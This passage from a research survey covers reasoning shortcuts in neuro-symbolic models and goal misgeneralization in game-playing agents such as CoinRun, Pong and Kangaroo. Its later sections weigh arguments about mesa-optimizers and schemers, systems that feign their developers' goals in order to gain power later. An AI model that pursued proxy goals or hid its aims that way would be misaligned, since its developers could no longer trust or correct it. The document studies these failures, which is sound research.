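The sum counts every assignment that gives the right labels, and the last term subtracts the correct assignment.

For the car, only a clear road permits "go", so the network must recognize a clear road correctly. The other three scenes all mean "stop", and the network can assign any of the three "stop" concept combinations to each of them. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, of which 26 are shortcuts. The next table shows how different training data change the count.

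| What the training data contain | Assignments that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| The car's decision in all four scenes | 27 | 26 |
| The car's decision, but no scene with both a red light and a pedestrian | 36 | 35 |
| The car's decision, plus both concept labels for the scene with only a pedestrian | 9 | 8 |
| The car's decision, plus a label for pedestrians in every scene | 4 | 3 |
| The car's decision and the ambulance's decision in every scene | 4 | 3 |
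| The car's decision, plus both concept labels in every scene | 1 | 0 |

Adding the ambulance's decisions helps exactly as much as labelling the pedestrians, because those decisions show whether a pedestrian is there. With any of the three remaining shortcuts, the model misjudges whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present. This error doesn't change either vehicle's decision, but it might change a decision made under a third rule.

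Restricting the network can also reduce the number of shortcuts. If one detector receives only the traffic light and another only the road, the correct assignment is the only one that fits the car's decisions. But this doesn't always remove every shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the subject, gives the example of a label that shows whether two bits differ. Sixteen assignments fit the label, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the same detector reads each bit separately, one shortcut remains, which reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

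The count grows quickly in larger tasks. If M combinations of concepts lead to the same label, the network can permute or merge them in Mᴹ ways. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so the network can assign those pairs in ten billion ways and still get that one sum right.

### How often it happens

The introduction also shows how a reasoning shortcut can fail on new data even when the rule stays the same. Suppose a model learns to read handwritten digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Given the new pair 2 and 4, it then answers 7 instead of 6. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data removes every shortcut, as long as the model reads each digit separately.

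Training on the products as well as the two original sums would still leave at least one incorrect reading, although the introduction states that only the correct one would remain. A model that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 gets both sums and both products right, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter in either operation.

Marconato and colleagues (2023) tested three neuro-symbolic methods on digit addition. They trained models on every combination of digits and kept 30 per method that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Depending on the method, between 83% and 100% of these had learned a reasoning shortcut, compared with none of the models that processed each digit separately.

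Processing the digits separately did not ensure that the models identified them correctly when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 85% and 99% for the sums but below 1% for the digits. Checking only the sums would not have revealed this failure. A developer who reused the digit predictions for multiplication would get mostly wrong answers.

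Training on a second task could solve the problem. In another experiment with a few pairs of digits, models trained only on addition had a digit F1 of about 0%, and those trained only on multiplication had 38–78%. Training on both tasks raised it to at least 98% for all three methods.

The problem also appeared in real dashboard-camera images with 21 concepts and four possible actions. One method had an F1 of 71.4% for the actions and only 39.4% for the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept F1 to 60.5% but lowered the action F1 to 68.2%. The labels didn't fix the concepts for left turns, because many of the human labels for those concepts were wrong.

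### What the remedies cost

The remedies mostly work by adding information or by restricting what the network can learn.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Penalize wrong concepts directly | Expensive, and may have to cover every combination of concepts |
| Further tasks | Add labels that depend on the same concepts in other ways | Someone has to find tasks that separate the concepts |
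| Prototypes | Compare each input with a few labelled examples of each concept | Examples of a concept must form a distinct cluster |
| Reconstruction | Requires the concepts to retain enough information to redraw the input | Impractical for street scenes, and two concepts can still trade places |
| Separate processing | Gives the network one object at a time | Requires a reliable way to separate the objects |
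| Entropy penalty | Encourages the network to use all the concept values | Cheap, but offers no guarantee |

On the 16 pairs of digits, no single remedy was enough for any of the three methods. Combining concept labels, reconstruction and an entropy penalty raised the digit F1 to 96% and 98% for two of them, but only to 47% for the third.

When developers can't remove the shortcuts, they can try to detect them. The bears method trains 5 to 10 concept predictors that all fit the labels but differ as much as possible. If one predictor treats pedestrians as red lights and another does the reverse, their average is uncertain about both concepts but remains confident about green lights. Teney and colleagues trained image classifiers to disagree for much the same reason. The disagreement shows people which concepts to label first, though not which meaning is right. Marconato and colleagues report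 that choosing examples this way takes fewer labels than using an ordinary model's uncertainty, because ordinary models are often confident about wrong concepts.

### When the rules remove the failure

If a model applies fixed, correct rules to its concepts, then predicting the right concepts guarantees the right label, even for a combination of concepts that never occurred in training. A learned label predictor can get such a combination wrong even when the concepts are right.

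The rules ensure the right concepts only if no other concepts would fit the training labels. For two yes-or-no concepts C₁ and C₂, a label equal to 2C₁ + C₂ has a different value for each of the four combinations, so a model that always predicts it correctly must have both concepts right on the training distribution. But such a label encodes both concept labels, and an opaque network could learn from it too. With the rule "C₁ or C₂", three combinations share a label, so a model can predict every label correctly while its concepts are wrong. The error may stay hidden until the model faces a new rule or a new combination where the wrong concepts change the answer.

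A network that learned the right concepts in training may still fail to recognize them after a shift, as happened with De Felice and colleagues' coloured digits. Neither the rules nor a formal proof about them can correct that. An engineer could prove that the ambulance stops whenever its "pedestrian" concept is on, and the proof would be valid for the model in the example because that concept never turns on.

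## Does an interpretable agent pursue the intended goal in a new environment?

An agent can recognize everything around it correctly and still pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. Researchers have produced this failure in simple video games, and in one of them, Pong, they tested whether agents that work through named concepts avoid it.

### A coin at the end of every level

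In CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels, the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then put it in random places in the test levels. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

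"Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in training, so the training levels can't show which goal is intended. A success rate alone can also hide an agent's failure to pursue the intended goal. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, even though it did not seek out the coin. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%.

More varied training levels largely solved the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more often in the test. An agent that only runs right still hits many of these coins by accident, so if the 55.5% figure applies here too, fewer than 1% of the training levels penalized running past the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough.

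How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a region near the corner during training, the agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

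### How a concept agent plays Pong

All those agents were opaque networks. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that people can read, called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), in four stages:

1. A detector lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. Functions chosen by people compute relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
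3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these numbers.
4. After training, an algorithm converts the network into a decision tree that imitates it.

In a skiing game, for example, the tree chose to turn right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away.

In Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree for Pong looked stranger because it largely ignored the ball and chose its moves by comparing the height of its own paddle with the height of the opponent's. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal.

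Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent, which kept playing as before. They compared ordinary deep networks with unguided SCoBots, which could use every object, and guided SCoBots. For the guided ones, people had removed the opponent from the list of objects, along with colours and several relations they considered unimportant. A random player scores −20.7 on ordinary Pong, and the human reference score is 14.6.

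| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 16.4 | About as bad as random play |
| Unguided SCoBot | 17.2 | About as bad as random play |
| Guided SCoBot | 17.5 | Still able to play |

The unguided SCoBots had therefore learned the same shortcut as the deep networks, even though they worked through named objects and relations. Only the human correction made a difference. The relations may even have made the shortcut easier to express, since "vertical distance to the opponent" was available as an input, just like "vertical distance to the ball".

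Hiding the opponent is a harsh test for any agent that uses information about it, because a missing object is an unfamiliar input. But the test involves no shift for the guided agents. They never received the opponent's position, and the opponent behaves the same whether or not it is visible, so their inputs are the same in both versions of the game. An opaque network trained with the opponent erased from its input images would be protected in the same way.

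Delfosse and colleagues suggest that a user could correct the agent by removing just the distance between the two paddles, but in their experiment they removed the opponent altogether. Removing only the distance might not have worked, because a network that still receives both paddles' heights can compute the difference itself. When the researchers removed all such relations, the neural versions of their agents did noticeably worse on only one of nine games.

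The readable tree helped the researchers find the shortcut. Saliency maps of a deep network marked both paddles and the ball, so the network seemed to be playing sensibly. The tree showed how the agent used the opponent's position, which gave the researchers the idea of hiding that position.

### The kangaroo that stayed to fight

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay there and fight. Delfosse and colleagues gave the guided SCoBots an extra reward for moving up and for moving along each floor in the right direction. These agents completed the level and averaged 4,050 points. The unguided SCoBots averaged 2,777 and the deep networks 790, and neither completed the level.

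This problem differs from the one in CoinRun. The Kangaroo agents pursued the goal that a badly designed reward specified, in the same environment they had trained in. The solution didn't depend on the agent being interpretable. Since the extra reward requires only the kangaroo's position, the researchers could have given it to the deep networks too.

Such corrections can introduce new mistakes. In the skiing game, an extra reward based on the distance to the next pair of flags produced an agent that stopped between the flags. The researchers had to add a reward for speed. With both rewards, the guided agents scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 for the unguided ones and −4,336 for people.

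In all the main tests, the researchers read the objects directly from the game's memory, which assumes a ready-made object detector. They also trained the neural versions of their agents with 5% of objects missing and small random position errors. Performance was similar on every game except Kangaroo. This is encouraging, but random errors are easier to handle than a detector that fails systematically in a new environment, like the digit detector that relied on colour.

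### Easier games, lower scores

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduces altered Atari games, made by overwriting values in the games' memory. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. The opponent's position is then a poor guide to the ball's, but the opponent remains visible, so this is a cleaner test than hiding it. Deep networks trained on ordinary Pong with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method, scored 16.0 on the original and −12.6 against this "lazy" opponent. Networks trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1, so the altered game is not too hard to learn. The human volunteers, who were beginners, scored −13.7 and −12.2, so the networks trained on ordinary Pong fell to about beginner level against the lazy opponent.

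A low score on an altered game isn't always evidence of a shortcut. When the researchers removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo, the networks' score fell from 1,838 to zero, while people's rose from 2,344 to 12,200. But networks trained on the altered version also scored zero. Without monkeys to punch, an agent has to climb a long way before it earns much, and the agents trained with PPO didn't learn to do so in the training time they had.

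Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the collection to more than 200 variations and tested object-based agents as well. They chose 15 changes that should make a game easier or leave it about as hard, and had about 130 people play. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. To compare agents across games, the researchers measured the change in performance as

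[(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M and M′ are the agent's scores on the original and altered games, and R and R′ are those of a random player. For example, their PPO network scored 18 on ordinary Pong and −15 against the lazy opponent. Using random scores of −20.7 and −20.1, that is a loss of 87%.

Every type of agent did worse overall on the altered games. SCoBots' performance fell the least, by about 20%, and by less than 30% on nine of the 15 games in the human study. Colour changes hardly affected the symbolic agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. If people had pruned these SCoBots' concepts, as they did for the guided Pong agents, some of the SCoBots' advantage would come from that correction.

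The size of an agent's performance loss also doesn't determine how well it scores. IMPALA, an opaque agent with a different network architecture, lost more than half its performance on ten of the 15 games, but it still averaged above expert human level across the whole set of altered games.

Some opaque agents also became more robust when they received less visual information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) introduced masks that hide everything on the screen except the relevant objects. A neural network still chooses the actions, so these agents are no easier to interpret than the original agent. "Binary masks" also reduce the objects to plain shapes. The table shows scores from the larger study, first on the original game and then on the altered one.

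| Game and change | Full picture | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout, player and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 |
| Boxing, players' positions switched | 99 → 57 | 94 → −53 | 96 → −65 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |

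The masks prevented most of the performance loss from the colour changes and much of the loss against the lazy opponent in Pong, even though the opponent was still visible. So better results against the lazy opponent don't require a readable policy. But the masked agents did much worse than the ordinary network when the boxers switched positions, and they failed completely when the cars stopped. They had also trained for 40 million frames rather than 200 million, which could explain some of the differences in either direction.

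### The argument from simplicity to proxy goals

If interpretability constraints favour simple policies, they could also favour simple goals that are wrong. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, gives a theoretical argument for this in the case of mesa-optimizers, trained systems that themselves search for actions that score well on an internal objective.

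Training selects a system for its behaviour on the training data, so it can select any internal objective that leads to good behaviour there. Many objectives usually do, and most of them would lead to different behaviour from the intended one on other data. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks doors. With so many wrong objectives available, some are probably simpler than the intended one, and a training process that favours short descriptions would tend to select one of those.

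The gap in length should be largest when the agent's inputs reveal little about the intended objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes. Early humans couldn't observe DNA, so a desire to spread it would have needed a detailed inborn model of genetics. The desires to eat and to avoid pain need a much shorter specification because they relate directly to what people sense.

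The argument applies directly to some interpretability constraints, since the paper lists sparse connections as a source of simplicity bias. By the same argument, this bias could improve an agent's abilities while giving it the wrong goal. For a long enough maze, a general method for finding a path has a shorter description than a list of every turn. A preference for short programs might therefore produce an agent that can solve any maze but uses this ability to find red objects.

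However, a less restricted model isn't necessarily safer. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that although a model with too little capacity may be unable to represent the intended objective, one with more capacity is more likely to become a mesa-optimizer.

### Replies to the argument

Belrose and Pope criticize related arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly dispute the claim that advanced AI systems will probably become schemers, which pretend to share their developers' goals to gain power later. One argument for this claim is that many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest cooperation.

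They reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should always fail on new data, since far more functions fit the training examples and fail elsewhere than fit and generalize. In one experiment they cite, researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but were less than 53% accurate on a two-class test. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although bad solutions lay close to its path. So the number of bad solutions is weak evidence about which solution training will find.

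This is a good reply to an argument that relies only on how many wrong objectives there are. But Hubinger and colleagues use that number to argue that some wrong objectives are simple, and then rely on simplicity bias to select one. Accuracy on ordinary test data also can't show whether an agent pursues the intended goal, because the CoinRun agents did well on new levels with the coin in its usual place. Belrose and Pope cite Miller and colleagues' finding that accuracy carries over to quite different test sets. But as Salaudeen and colleagues argued about image benchmarks, popular test sets rarely change the cues that would expose a shortcut.

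Their objection to the word "simple" applies more directly. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely goals short descriptions, then calling a goal simple just restates that it is likely. Under any other definition, someone has to show which goals real training favours. "Go right" is short in English, but it may not be simple for a network that sees pixels. In the digit experiment with an added pixel, a rule that was very easy to state was slower to learn when the pixel was dim.

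Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of neural networks are evidence against scheming. Networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. This bias isn't evidence against simple proxy goals in general, because an agent that always goes right, for example, never needs to change its behaviour.

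Finally, they doubt that a trained system has a single inner goal that explains what it does, and they see goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives this some support. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward during training. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. Someone who took the critic's estimates as the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

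### What the game experiments can test

CoinRun and Pong show that an agent can learn a proxy that fits its training environment and then pursue or rely on it in a new one. They don't show how often this happens, because researchers built or chose these tests to separate the proxy from the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, so it doesn't directly test the argument about systems that search internally.

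The experiments also don't establish that simplicity caused the agents to choose the proxy. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may be easier to learn because it uses simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. The second explanation fits another of their games, in which agents needed keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. The agents trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with plentiful keys instead, they went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. Finding keys comes before every reward and happens often, so an agent could learn to seek them even if "collect keys" were no simpler than "open chests".

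In another maze, the agents learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. "Yellow" and "line" are equally short descriptions, so a preference for short descriptions in English doesn't explain the result. Colour may be simpler than shape for a network, but the experiment didn't measure simplicity separately from the choice it was supposed to explain.

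The Pong result is also ambiguous. The SCoBots received paddle-to-paddle distance and paddle-to-ball distance as single inputs, and the flickering ball gives another reason for an agent to follow the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. The decision tree was also produced after training, so its simplicity can't have influenced what the original network learned.

Researchers could test the argument by training decision trees directly on ordinary Pong, with the same objects and relations but different size limits, and without removing any concepts by hand. They would then compare how trees with equal scores perform against the lazy opponent. If the smaller trees failed more often, that would support the argument for this game and this set of relations. The result could change if they replaced the distance to the opponent with a prediction of where the ball will land, because following the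 ball would then take fewer steps than following the opponent.
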